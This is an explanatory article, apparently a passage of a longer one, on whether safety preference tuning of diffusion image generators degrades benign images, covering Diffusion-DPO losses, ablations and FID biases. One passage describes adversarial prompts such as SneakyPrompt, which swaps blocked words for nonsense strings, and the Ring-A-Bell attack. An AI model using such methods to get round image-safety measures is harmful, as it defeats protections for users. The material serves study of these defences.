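# Image quality and prompt-following costs of safety preference tuning in diffusion models

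## What safety preference tuning is and what would count as a cost

Safety preference tuning trains an image generator to stop producing harmful pictures. Developers take a finished generator, the base model, and train it further on pairs of pictures, with the safe one marked as preferred and the unsafe one as rejected. Generators need some such safeguard because they learn from enormous collections of captioned web images, which include pornography and gore. Filters on prompts or finished pictures are an alternative, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlignGuard* that users can easily get around them, or switch them off once a developer has released the model openly. Preference tuning is harder to undo because it changes the model's own weights.

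Safety preference tuning changes the same weights that the model uses to generate images from benign prompts, meaning those that ask for nothing harmful. The tuning could therefore make ordinary images worse or make them follow the prompt less closely. Whether it does so depends partly on what we count as a loss and what we compare the tuned model with.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many of the safety studies use Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced its design. An autoencoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the model generates images on that grid. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Guided by those vectors, the denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, turns noise into an image step by step. The denoiser has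 about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers in the denoiser. At each position on the image grid, the network computes a query, compares it with a key for every word, and averages the words' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Where a bird's beak is forming, "yellow" and "beak" can therefore get high weights and "vase" a low one.

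Training needs only captioned images. The procedure takes an image x₀, picks a random time step t, and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε

The fixed numbers aₜ and bₜ set how much image and how much noise the mixture contains. The denoiser receives the mixture, the time step and the prompt p, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

ℓ(θ; x₀, p) = ‖ noise predicted with weights θ − ε ‖²

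To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture is left.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, added a device that makes the prompt count for more. They drop the prompt from a random fraction of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with text and without it. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

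guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

At w = 0, only the prediction with the prompt remains. A larger w pushes the image further in the direction the prompt adds, which makes individual samples look better but more alike. The value of w matters in any before-and-after comparison because changing it shifts the usual quality scores even when the model's weights stay the same.

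Retraining every weight is expensive, and a common economy is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. They freeze a weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B has size d × r and A has size r × k, with a small rank r. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights holds a million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for that layer holds 8,000. B starts at zero, so training begins at the base model. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ so that the adapter requires no extra computation when the model runs. Low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change but not how far it can move in them, so a small adapter can still alter a model a great deal.

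### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) began with language models, and Diffusion-DPO is its adaptation to image generators. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive it from an older recipe. In that recipe developers fit a reward model to human choices between images, then tune the generator to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of its starting point. The frozen copy is the reference model, and in safety tuning it is the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The best generator under these terms has a known form:

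tuned probability of an image ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Solving the formula for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for every image made from one prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that one image beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels, so the loss depends only on the tuned and reference models, and DPO does not need a separate reward model.

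Diffusion models pose a further difficulty, because computing the probability of a finished image would require summing over every path of denoising steps that could have led to it. Diffusion-DPO avoids this sum by using Jensen's inequality to derive an upper bound on the loss that needs only one randomly chosen step at a time. At a single step, the log-probability ratio reduces to a difference between noise-prediction errors. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the original method also approximates the model's own reverse paths, which are intractable to sample, by adding noise to the finished image.

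Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write out the result in full. For a prompt p, a preferred image x⁺ and a rejected image x⁻:

Δ = [ℓ(θ; x⁺, p) − ℓ(ref; x⁺, p)] − [ℓ(θ; x⁻, p) − ℓ(ref; x⁻, p)]

loss = −log σ(−β T ω Δ)

Here ℓ is the noise-prediction error from above, computed once with the tuned weights θ and once with the reference weights. The bracket for x⁺ is negative when the tuned model is better than the reference at denoising the preferred image, and the bracket for x⁻ is positive when it is worse at denoising the rejected one. Both lower Δ, and training drives Δ below zero. T is the number of time steps, ω is a weight that depends on how noisy step t is, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

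The higher β is, the closer the tuned model stays to the base model. At the start, the tuned model equals the reference, so Δ is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. As Δ falls, the loss and its gradient approach zero. Once β T ω Δ reaches −5, the loss is below 0.01 and the pair has little further effect on the model. That happens at a Δ of −0.001 if β T ω is 5,000, and at −0.01 if it is 500. Lai and colleagues warn that a low β reduces diversity and can make training unstable or lead to reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the objective with images people don't want.

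Adjusting β is therefore a natural way to vary the strength of safety training. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) test five values between 100 and 2,000 to see how much of the base model's behaviour remains at each level of safety.

### How safe and unsafe pictures enter the loss

In ordinary preference tuning, people pick the better of two images made from the same prompt. In safety tuning, the safe image is designated as the better one in advance. Liu and colleagues build their pairs automatically. A language model turns a concept such as "homicide" into an unsafe prompt, then rewrites the prompt to remove the unsafe element while changing as little else as possible. The base model generates an image from each prompt. Their dataset, CoProV2, contains 23,690 prompt pairs across 723 harmful concepts, and they train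 on 15,690 of them.

The main term of Liu and colleagues' loss applies Diffusion-DPO to the unsafe prompt, with the safe image as x⁺ and the unsafe image as x⁻. A request for a murder scene should then produce something like the same scene without the murder. They recognise a risk in rewarding the model for images that don't match their prompt, so they add a second term that pairs the same two images with the safe prompt, which the preferred image does match.

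Park and colleagues focus on the image pairs used for training. A model that learns to avoid a photograph of a naked woman in a forest may also learn to avoid women and forests, unless the paired safe image includes both. Swapping words in the prompt often changes the background as well as the clothing, so they make the safe image from the unsafe one. They add noise to the unsafe image, then denoise it with guidance away from "naked" and, where possible, towards "dressed". The two images then share a layout and differ mainly in the unsafe content. They also penalise any change in the model's output on pure noise, because they found in early trials that the β penalty alone preserved too little.

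Lei and colleagues decide which image in each pair is preferred based on a simulated user's profile. If the profile tolerates a concept and the prompt asks for it, the unsafe image becomes the preferred one. This shows that the Diffusion-DPO loss has no term for harm, and that the safety training comes from which pairs are chosen and how each is labeled.

### How researchers score safety

The most common score on general collections of unsafe prompts is the inappropriate probability (IP). Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, together with I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts likely to produce hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images. They generate ten images per prompt and run two classifiers on each, Q16 for a wide range of offensive content and NudeNet for nudity. IP is the share of images that at least one classifier flags.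 Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.39, although only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording.

Classifier errors affect IP. Schramowski and colleagues say that Q16 flags some unobjectionable images, with a false positive rate of roughly 9%. Liu and colleagues report an IP of 0.06 for their harmless benchmark, which uses captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A tuned model with an IP near 0.06 may therefore have very few unsafe images left to remove. IP also depends on the judge. For the I2P prompts, Liu and colleagues report an IP of 0.36 using Q16 and NudeNet, while Lei and colleagues report 0.78 using a vision-language model. Differences between the generators may explain part of that gap, but IP figures are clearly hard to compare across papers.

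The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of unsafe or adversarial prompts that still yield an image flagged as unsafe. An adversarial prompt is one written to get past the safety measure. An attack called SneakyPrompt, for example, replaces a blocked word with a nonsense string that has much the same effect on the model, as in "A grponypui man riding a bike". Park and colleagues report the defence success rate, which is the share of prompts that don't yield a flagged image. ASR is a share of prompts and IP is a share of images, so the two can differ widely. With ten images per prompt and one flagged image in each set, IP is 0.1, but ASR is 100% if one flagged image counts as a success.

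Researchers compute both scores on prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. A generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would score very well on both, so neither score measures image quality or prompt-following.

### The alignment tax and two quantities it is not

The alignment tax is the loss of quality or prompt following on benign prompts that the safety training itself causes. Comparing the tuned model only with the base model can't isolate this loss, because additional training can change both even without a safety signal. Isolating it requires a score Q on benign prompts, with higher being better, for three models: the base model, the tuned model, and a matched control. The control trains on the same data, for as long and with the same kind of adapter, but without the safety signal. One could build it by randomly shuffling which image in each pair counts as preferred. Comparing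 the three models' scores then gives three distinct quantities.

- The raw change is Q(base) − Q(tuned). Any table that sets a safety-tuned model beside its base model gives this figure.
- The alignment tax is Q(control) − Q(tuned).
- The least achievable loss is the smallest drop on benign prompts that any method, at any setting, could reach while still meeting a given level of safety.

Suppose the base model scores 80 and the tuned model 76, a raw loss of 4 points. If the control scores 77, then 3 of those points come from further training on this particular set of synthetic pictures, and the tax is 1. The raw change can also understate the tax. If the extra training improves the model, so that the control scores 84 while the tuned model stays at 80, the raw change is zero but the tax is 4. The raw change matters most for choosing between the base and tuned models, but the tax is needed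 to judge whether safety and quality conflict.

A measured loss in image quality or prompt-following applies only to one method at one setting, and a poorly designed method can lose far more than necessary. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) give a lower bound in *SPOT* on how much a model must change to become safer. If images are scored for risk from 0 to 1, the average risk on a prompt cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of images, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any set of images. Cutting the risk on a prompt from 0.4 to 0.1 therefore requires a departure of at least 0.3 from the base model's distribution for that prompt. Where the risk is already close to zero, the bound requires almost no change, so a model could in principle become safe and leave benign prompts alone. But the bound does not guarantee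 that training one shared set of weights will find such a model.

On unsafe prompts, safety tuning is meant to make the model depart from the prompt. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes a fundamental conflict between prompt fidelity and safety on these prompts, because rewarding the model for matching the text also rewards it for producing the harm. If someone asks for a naked figure in a forest and the tuned model draws a clothed one, the image matches the prompt less well because the training worked, so the mismatch should not count as a cost.

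The choice of test prompts therefore matters a lot. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists how twelve safety methods were tested for their effect on the model's usefulness. Nine were tested at least partly on COCO captions. One, STEREO, was tested on the unsafe prompts of I2P, so its results mix intended and unintended losses.

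Some cases are borderline. If a prompt asks for nudity in a forest and the model leaves out both, the user loses something harmless, but the loss falls outside the tax because the prompt was not benign. If a user asks for a kitchen and the model leaves out the knives, the loss is part of the tax. Liu and colleagues give a kitchen with knives as an example of a safe image.

### The argument for "no cost" and the claim against it

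Developers of these methods tend to report that safety tuning does not degrade ordinary images. Liu and colleagues say AlignGuard prevents inappropriate outputs "without impacting generative capabilities on safe prompts". Park and colleagues report no significant degradation on unrelated topics. Both groups rely mainly on FID, which measures the distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, and CLIP score, which is the similarity between an image and its prompt as computed by the CLIP model.

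1. Safety rose: IP or ASR fell by a wide margin.
2. On benign prompts, FID and CLIP score hardly moved.
3. These scores would have moved had there been damage.
4. The comparisons were fair.

Together, these premises imply that the safety training did little or no harm to results on benign prompts. Anyone can check premises 1 and 2 against a results table. Premise 3 is about the measuring tools, and the argument depends heavily on it, because without it an unchanged score isn't evidence of an unchanged model. Premise 4 covers the remaining requirements: the same prompts and guidance for every model, suitable settings for competing methods, and some reason to interpret a raw change as harm from the safety training.

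Yousaf and colleagues reject this view but describe how it took hold. Early methods made models safer but visibly reduced performance. Recent ones, such as DES, combine strong safety with FID and CLIP scores close to those of the base model, which suggests that the trade-off is "largely resolved". Yousaf and colleagues think both scores are too coarse to detect the failures that matter most for prompt following, such as a beak of the wrong color or the wrong number of vases. When they check images object by object, with questions about counts, attributes and relations, leading safety-aligned models consistently do worse than the base model. Yousaf and colleagues thus accept premises 1 and 2 of the numbered argument and deny premise 3.

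Their claim of hidden damage depends on the question-based test being reliable, and the drop they report is a raw change from the base model. The methods whose inner workings they analyse retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser frozen, whereas Liu and colleagues and Park and colleagues do the reverse and tune the denoiser with adapters. The claim therefore applies to safety preference tuning only if training on image pairs can do similar damage inside the denoiser.

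## How training on safe and unsafe image pairs can harm ordinary images

Training on image pairs can damage the denoiser in at least four ways. The loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images in a pair. Unsafe prompts paired with safe images can teach the model to give less weight to text. Paired images often differ in more than safety, and the model may learn those differences too. The loss may also constrain the model too weakly to stay close to its starting point. Experiments on safety-tuned models show damage from this weak constraint, and one ablation is consistent with harm from mismatched prompts. The evidence that denoising can worsen as the loss falls comes from ordinary preference tuning, and the evidence that models learn differences unrelated to safety is mostly a few example images.

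### The loss can fall while both images get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on Δ, the change in the model's error on the preferred image minus the change in its error on the rejected one. Suppose the base model has an error of 0.100 on both images and β T ω is 500. If tuning moves the errors to 0.097 and 0.104, Δ is −0.003 − 0.004 = −0.007. If tuning moves them to 0.103 and 0.110, Δ is 0.003 − 0.010, which is also −0.007. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.03 either way, although in the second case the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image.

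Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, observed this in practice. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices between generated images, and tracked the two errors separately. The gap between them widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. With prolonged training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the error on the preferred image and g⁻ the gradient of the error on the rejected image. A step of size η changes the weights by

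change in weights = −η (g⁺ − λ g⁻)

where λ is the weight on the rejected image. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO has λ = 1. (The sigmoid in the loss scales both gradients equally, so it doesn't affect the direction of the step.) For a small step, the error on the preferred image changes by about

−η (‖g⁺‖² − λ g⁺·g⁻)

The same weights denoise both images, so training the model to denoise the rejected image worse can also make it denoise the preferred one worse. A training step does this when λ times the dot product g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². If the dot product is zero or negative, pushing away from the rejected image does not harm the preferred one.

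Fu and colleagues therefore shrink the rejected image's gradient whenever it threatens the preferred image. They set

λ_safe = (1 − μ) ‖g⁺‖² / (g⁺·g⁻)

where μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. They cap λ_safe at 1, and use 1 when the dot product is zero or negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g⁺ = (1, 0), g⁻ = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. Then ‖g⁺‖² is 1 and the dot product of g⁺ and g⁻ is 2. This makes λ_safe 0.5 with no margin and 0.4 with a margin of μ = 0.2.

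| λ | Change in preferred error | Change in rejected error | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Diffusion-DPO) | +0.010 | +0.030 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 (μ = 0) | 0 | +0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 (μ = 0.2) | −0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO widens the gap fastest and is the only setting that makes the preferred image worse. With the margin, the preferred image improves, but the gap widens a tenth as fast.

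Computing the full gradients separately would add about 72% to the training time, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the model's output and rely on μ to compensate for the difference. They also point out that their guarantee holds only to first order, so a training step can still raise the error on the preferred image if the error surface curves sharply.

The imbalance tends to grow during training. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preference*, note that the gradient of a squared error grows and shrinks with the error. As training lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one, the preferred image therefore influences the updates less and the rejected image influences them more. In their own variant of Diffusion-DPO, the part of the loss for preferred outputs failed to improve until they balanced the two gradients, and they argue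 that other methods built on Diffusion-DPO have the same problem. *PrefPI* (2026), which uses Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, describes the same weakness and limits how far the error on rejected samples can rise. The sigmoid restrains training only once the gap is wide, so it does not protect the preferred image before then.

How much this harms finished images varies widely. Fu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter generator, with plain Diffusion-DPO. Its score fell from 0.66 to 0.23 on GenEval, an object-focused test of whether images match their prompts, and from 85.75 to 58.97 on DPG-Bench, another test of prompt following. At a hundredth of the learning rate, both scores barely changed. At the original learning rate but with the safeguard, they rose above their starting values, to 0.71 and 86.36. Since the safeguard changes only the weight on the rejected image, this is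 good evidence that the push away from rejected images caused the drop.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better, with plain Diffusion-DPO beating the base model on all five automatic scores that Fu and colleagues report. These include CLIP score and several preference scores, which come from models trained on human choices between images. On one preference score, ImageReward, the base model scored −0.05, plain Diffusion-DPO 0.17 and the safeguarded version 0.62. Scores can therefore improve while the error on preferred images rises, at least for a while. In a longer run, two of the preference scores rose early and then levelled off or declined.

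The FID results are less favourable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that FID on COCO rose during training under Diffusion-DPO and several variants, on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. It also rose with the safeguard from Fu and colleagues, although plain Diffusion-DPO had the worst FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Protecting the preferred image evidently doesn't stop all of the drift. Meng and colleagues, who work with paintings, likewise found that Diffusion-DPO raised FID from 89.48 to 93.12 on SDXL and from 95.69 to 104.79 on FLUX, while every preference score improved.

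Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to how the loss measures error. Natural images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible grids of numbers. Moving along the surface changes what a picture shows, while moving off it produces something that no longer looks like a picture. The squared error treats both kinds of movement alike. To illustrate, they trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle placed in 32-dimensional space, then tuned it to prefer the right half. Diffusion-DPO moved the points to the right but left many off the circle.

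The proposed remedy penalises errors more heavily in directions where the base model's prediction is most sensitive. It lowered FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from around 20 to 16.65. People's preference for pictures that look unlike COCO photographs cannot alone explain why FID rises, because all the methods were trained on the same preference data.

None of these experiments used safety pairs. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues plot the errors on safe and unsafe images separately, so it is only plausible that both errors also rise in safety tuning. There is some reason to worry, because developers build safety pairs to look alike, which makes the two gradients more likely to point in similar directions.

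### Mismatched prompts can teach the model to disregard text

In safety tuning, the preferred image deliberately fails to show part of what the unsafe prompt requests. The two loss terms that Liu and colleagues add together use the same pair of images but different prompts, the unsafe p_unsafe and its safe rewriting p_safe:

L_align = Diffusion-DPO loss(prompt p_unsafe; preferred x_safe; rejected x_unsafe)

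L_con = Diffusion-DPO loss(prompt p_safe; preferred x_safe; rejected x_unsafe)

total loss = L_align + L_con

When a prompt mentions blood but the preferred image has none, the denoiser can lower its error on that image by learning that "blood" should produce something harmless. It can also give less weight to the prompt in general, for example by weakening the cross-attention layers through which text enters. L_align doesn't distinguish between these solutions, but the second also weakens the model's response to harmless details, such as a request for a yellow beak.

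L_con is meant to discourage the broad solution. It trains the model on the same safe image with a prompt that describes it, so attending to the text helps the model denoise the image. This protection is indirect, because x_safe is the preferred image in both terms and a model that favoured it regardless of the prompt would do well on both. Neither term includes a prompt unrelated to harm, such as a request for two vases on a table.

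Liu and colleagues tested training without L_con. They also tried two other kinds of preferred image: a completely black frame, and the unsafe image with a warning sign on top to imitate a language model's refusal. They computed IP on unsafe prompts from their own dataset, and FID and CLIP score on 3,000 COCO captions. The base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has an IP of 0.51, an FID of 69.77 and a CLIP score of 33.52.

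| Training setup | IP (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image preferred | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign preferred | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image, without L_con | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Paired safe image, with L_con (full method) | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Removing L_con raises FID by 3.86 and lowers CLIP score by 1.54, so images for benign prompts get worse on both measures. The paper's text gives the opposite result, "lower FID and higher CLIP scores". This is probably a slip, because the same sentence ends with the conclusion that L_con helps preserve the model's abilities, which agrees with the table.

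Tuning without L_con lowers the base model's CLIP score by 2.74 points, while tuning with it lowers the score by 1.20. L_con prevents a little over half of the loss in prompt following, as far as CLIP score can measure it. It also prevents about three quarters of the rise in FID. One would expect this if mismatched prompts teach the model to ignore text.

The ablation doesn't prove that mechanism. Removing L_con also removes half of the training signal, and IP gets worse too, from 0.07 to 0.16, so the version without L_con may just be less well trained. A better test would keep both terms and vary only how badly the preferred images match their unsafe prompts, or measure directly how much the denoiser's prediction changes when the prompt changes.

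The black-image result is more striking. Training the model to prefer black frames on unsafe prompts raised FID by more than 15 points on COCO captions, which have nothing to do with harm. What the model learns from unsafe prompts therefore also affects the images it generates for ordinary ones.

Park and colleagues leave the cross-attention layers untrained. They want the safety training to depend less on the wording of prompts, so that an attacker can't get around it by rephrasing. This also removes one way the model could learn to disregard text, but the other layers can still change how the denoiser uses the information that cross-attention supplies.

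### Accidental differences between the paired images

The loss does not distinguish safety from other differences between the two images in a pair. If the safe images in a dataset are usually brighter than the unsafe ones, the loss rewards brightness as well as safety. Differences that vary randomly from pair to pair should largely cancel out over a large dataset, but consistent ones will not.

The prompt-rewriting method that Liu and colleagues use makes consistent differences between the paired images likely. They aim for minimal changes between the prompts, but they instruct the language model to turn the core idea into "a very positive statement". The rewritten prompt can even be the opposite of the original, provided it is very positive. A prompt about a riot could become one about a street party. The resulting images would differ in violence, but also in facial expressions, colours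 and probably weather. A model trained on many such pairs might make benign images more cheerful than the user wanted. Liu and colleagues don't test for this, and FID and CLIP score on COCO captions would be poor ways to detect it.

To avoid such differences, Park and colleagues edit the unsafe image instead of rewriting its prompt. In their example images, the edited picture keeps coarse features of the original that a reworded prompt changes. They use SDEdit, which starts by adding noise to the image, and set the noise level at three quarters of the way to pure noise. Too little noise would leave the nudity in place, and too much would let the background change as well.

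The nudity data consisted of 256 image pairs, all made from the prompt "naked". Each image was checked with NudeNet and regenerated if it was meant to be unsafe but contained no nudity, or was meant to be safe but contained some.

Violence is harder to isolate in this way. Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, with 64 pairs for each. They paired "a man, bleeding" with "a man, in comfort", and "a man, suffering" with "a man, enjoying". Even if the layout stays the same, the pictures in these pairs will differ in posture, expression and mood. Park and colleagues found training on violence less stable than training on nudity, and they trained a separate adapter for each of the four concepts before merging the adapters. They attribute the difficulty to violence being more abstract and complex. That explanation is consistent with the violence pairs being less closely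 matched, but it doesn't show that poor matching caused the difficulty.

The evidence for editing over rewriting consists of example images. Training one model on rewritten pairs and another on edited pairs, then comparing their benign images, would settle the question, but Park and colleagues don't do this.

The ablation by Liu and colleagues offers some evidence that cleaner pairs do less damage to ordinary images. A warning-sign pair consists of the same picture with and without a sign, so it has almost no accidental differences. The version trained on these pairs was as safe, measured by IP, as the one trained on paired safe images without L_con (0.16 for both), but its FID was almost 5 points lower and its CLIP score more than 2 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions differ in more than how clean their pairs are. A model that learned to draw warning signs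 might also lower its IP by covering up unsafe content without having unlearned it.

Liu and colleagues also trained on 10%, 25% and 50% of their data. The CLIP score on COCO was about 27.3 each time, compared with 32.32 when they used all of it. This pattern is hard to interpret, but something besides the amount of data probably changed between the 50% run and the full one. More pairs should help accidental differences cancel out, but that would improve the score gradually, and it didn't improve at all between 10% and 50%.

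### A weak pull towards the base model

The penalty that β controls is meant to cover the model's whole distribution of images. But in the loss that developers compute, the base model appears only through its errors on the two training images. Benign prompts that are absent from the training data don't directly affect the loss, so it can't measure damage to the images they produce. The loss also doesn't penalize a rise in error that affects both training images equally, because such a rise leaves Δ unchanged.

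A very small β removes even the restraint that the sigmoid provides. When z = β T ω Δ is close to zero, the loss is approximately

log 2 + z/2

which is a straight line. Its slope doesn't flatten as the gap widens, so training keeps lowering the error on safe images and raising it on unsafe ones without a natural stopping point. Park and colleagues tested this limit and found that images became somewhat degraded and that results for unrelated concepts changed.

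Because β alone had preserved too little in their early trials, they add an output-preserving term:

L_prior = ‖ base model's prediction on x_T − tuned model's prediction on x_T ‖²

total loss = Diffusion-DPO loss + γ L_prior

Here x_T is pure noise, the input to the first step of generation, and γ sets the strength of the term. The term uses pure noise because inputs at less noisy steps still hold traces of the training image. Making the tuned model match the base model on a half-noised unsafe image would preserve the knowledge that training is trying to remove. Matching on pure noise doesn't interfere with the unlearning, and it needs no extra images.

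To test the term, Park and colleagues trained models to avoid nudity, some with the term and some without. They measured safety with Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts whose embeddings resemble those of unsafe prompts. To measure preservation, they gave the base and tuned models the same COCO captions and starting noise, then compared the images using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. At a similar level of safety, models trained with the term stayed noticeably closer to the base model. The difference was largest at small values of β, where images for COCO captions became unrecognisable without the term but remained plausible with it at the same β.

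This is the clearest evidence that training on safe and unsafe pairs can itself ruin benign images. The model was trained on safety pairs and tested on harmless prompts, and adding a constraint that kept it close to the base model was enough to prevent the worst damage. The result comes from strong tuning, though, so it is weaker evidence about the larger values of β that a developer might choose. LPIPS also measures similarity to the base model's images, and a different image isn't necessarily worse. This hardly matters when the images are unrecognisable, but it matters for the smaller differences at higher β.

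Applying the output-preserving term only at the noisiest step may leave much of the generation process unprotected. Wang and colleagues tested where their own penalty on sensitive directions matters by applying it only above a given noise level and using ordinary Diffusion-DPO below it. Preference scores dropped most when they removed the penalty from the middle of the noise range, roughly steps 400 to 600, where an image's layout and coarse structure form. The penalty made little difference at the noisiest steps. They trained on ordinary preference pairs, not safety pairs, but if drift in safety tuning follows the same pattern, the output-preserving term protects the middle steps only indirectly, through the weights that all steps share.

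## What FID, CLIP score and aesthetic scores measure and miss

Safety tuning could make ordinary images less realistic, less varied or less faithful to their prompts, and each of the common scores responds to only some of these changes. FID and CLIP score can detect a complete breakdown. Liu and colleagues merged their safety adapters using task vectors, which adds together the changes each adapter makes. The merged model had an FID of 179.60 and a CLIP score of 4.80, compared with 69.77 and 33.52 for the base model. Moderate damage is much harder to detect, and either score can improve while the images get worse in another way.

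### FID compares two sets of images

To calculate the Fréchet Inception Distance, researchers pass a set of real photographs and a set of generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They record 2,048 numbers, called features, for each image. They then work out the mean and covariance of each set and treat both sets as Gaussian distributions. If the photographs have mean μ and covariance A, and the generated images have mean ν and covariance B, the distance is

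FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose that feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 among the photographs. A base model whose images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 gets an FID of 0² + 2² = 4. A tuned model with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 3.5 gets 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The tuned model has the better FID because its images vary almost as much as the photographs do, even though its typical image is further from the typical photograph.

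The formula for FID does not include the prompt. If a model drew vases when asked for a bird and a bird when asked for vases, its FID would not change, because the set of images would be the same. Mismatches between images and prompts affect FID only if they change the overall mix of images.

FID is also too high, on average, when researchers calculate it from a limited number of images. Even a perfect generator would get a positive score, because its sample would differ from the photographs by chance, and such differences add to the distance. The covariance matrix alone has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which researchers may be estimating from a few thousand images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that with N generated images

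average measured FID ≈ true FID + K / N

where K depends on the generator. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, estimated the size of the error for seven generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It averaged 3.6 points with 10,000 images, 1.7 with 20,000 and 0.6 with 50,000. Those figures put K at 31,000 to 36,000, so with 3,000 images the error would be around 12 points.

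### Why an FID of 70 and an FID of 17 are not comparable

Liu and colleagues report an FID of 69.77 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 3,000 COCO captions and their matching photographs. Yousaf and colleagues report 17.23 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 10,000 generated images. The two models are closely related, so most of the gap must come from how the groups measured FID.

The number of generated images accounts for perhaps 8 points of the gap, judging by the errors that Chen and colleagues found. A reference set of only 3,000 photographs biases FID further upward, because its mean and covariance are uncertain too. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes how resizing functions in common software libraries introduce artifacts, and how small differences in image processing can produce very different FIDs. Sample size alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 50 points,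 so the choice of photographs or the processing likely contributes as well.

Published FID scores differ even for the same model. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) reports an FID of 13.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 images, about 4 points lower than Yousaf and colleagues report. Going from 10,000 images to 30,000 would account for about 2.5 of those points.

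Percentage changes in FID are misleading because they depend on the starting FID, much of which may have nothing to do with image quality. Liu and colleagues found that FID rose by 1.19 after safety tuning, which is 1.7% of the starting value of 69.77. The same rise from a starting value of 17.23 would be 7%.

Comparing two models within one table is safer, because much of the bias cancels. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), halving the number of images from 50,000 to 25,000 raised FID by an average of 0.66 across a range of sampling settings. The standard deviation was only 0.16, and the ranking did not change.

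The cancellation is not guaranteed, however. Chong and Forsyth found that K varies between generators, and that two networks with the same architecture, trained separately, swapped places in the FID ranking as N changed. According to *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution. A safety-tuned model should have nearly the same K as its base model, but its K would probably be smaller if tuning made its images less varied. With 3,000 images, a 5% difference in K would shift FID by about 0.6 points, half the change Liu and colleagues measured.

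To correct for the effect of sample size (N), Chong and Forsyth calculate FID at several values of N, plot it against 1/N, and extend the line to 1/N = 0. Chen and colleagues refined this by giving more weight to the less noisy estimates and fitting a curve. With 10,000 images, their version had an average error of 0.14, about the same as the older correction with 50,000. Safety researchers could apply it to images they have already generated.

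### Why FID can improve when the images do not

Even with the bias corrected, a lower FID may not mean better images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved individual images, as measured by the preference score ImageReward. FID also improved when the reference dataset was photographs of faces, but it got worse when the reference was COCO.

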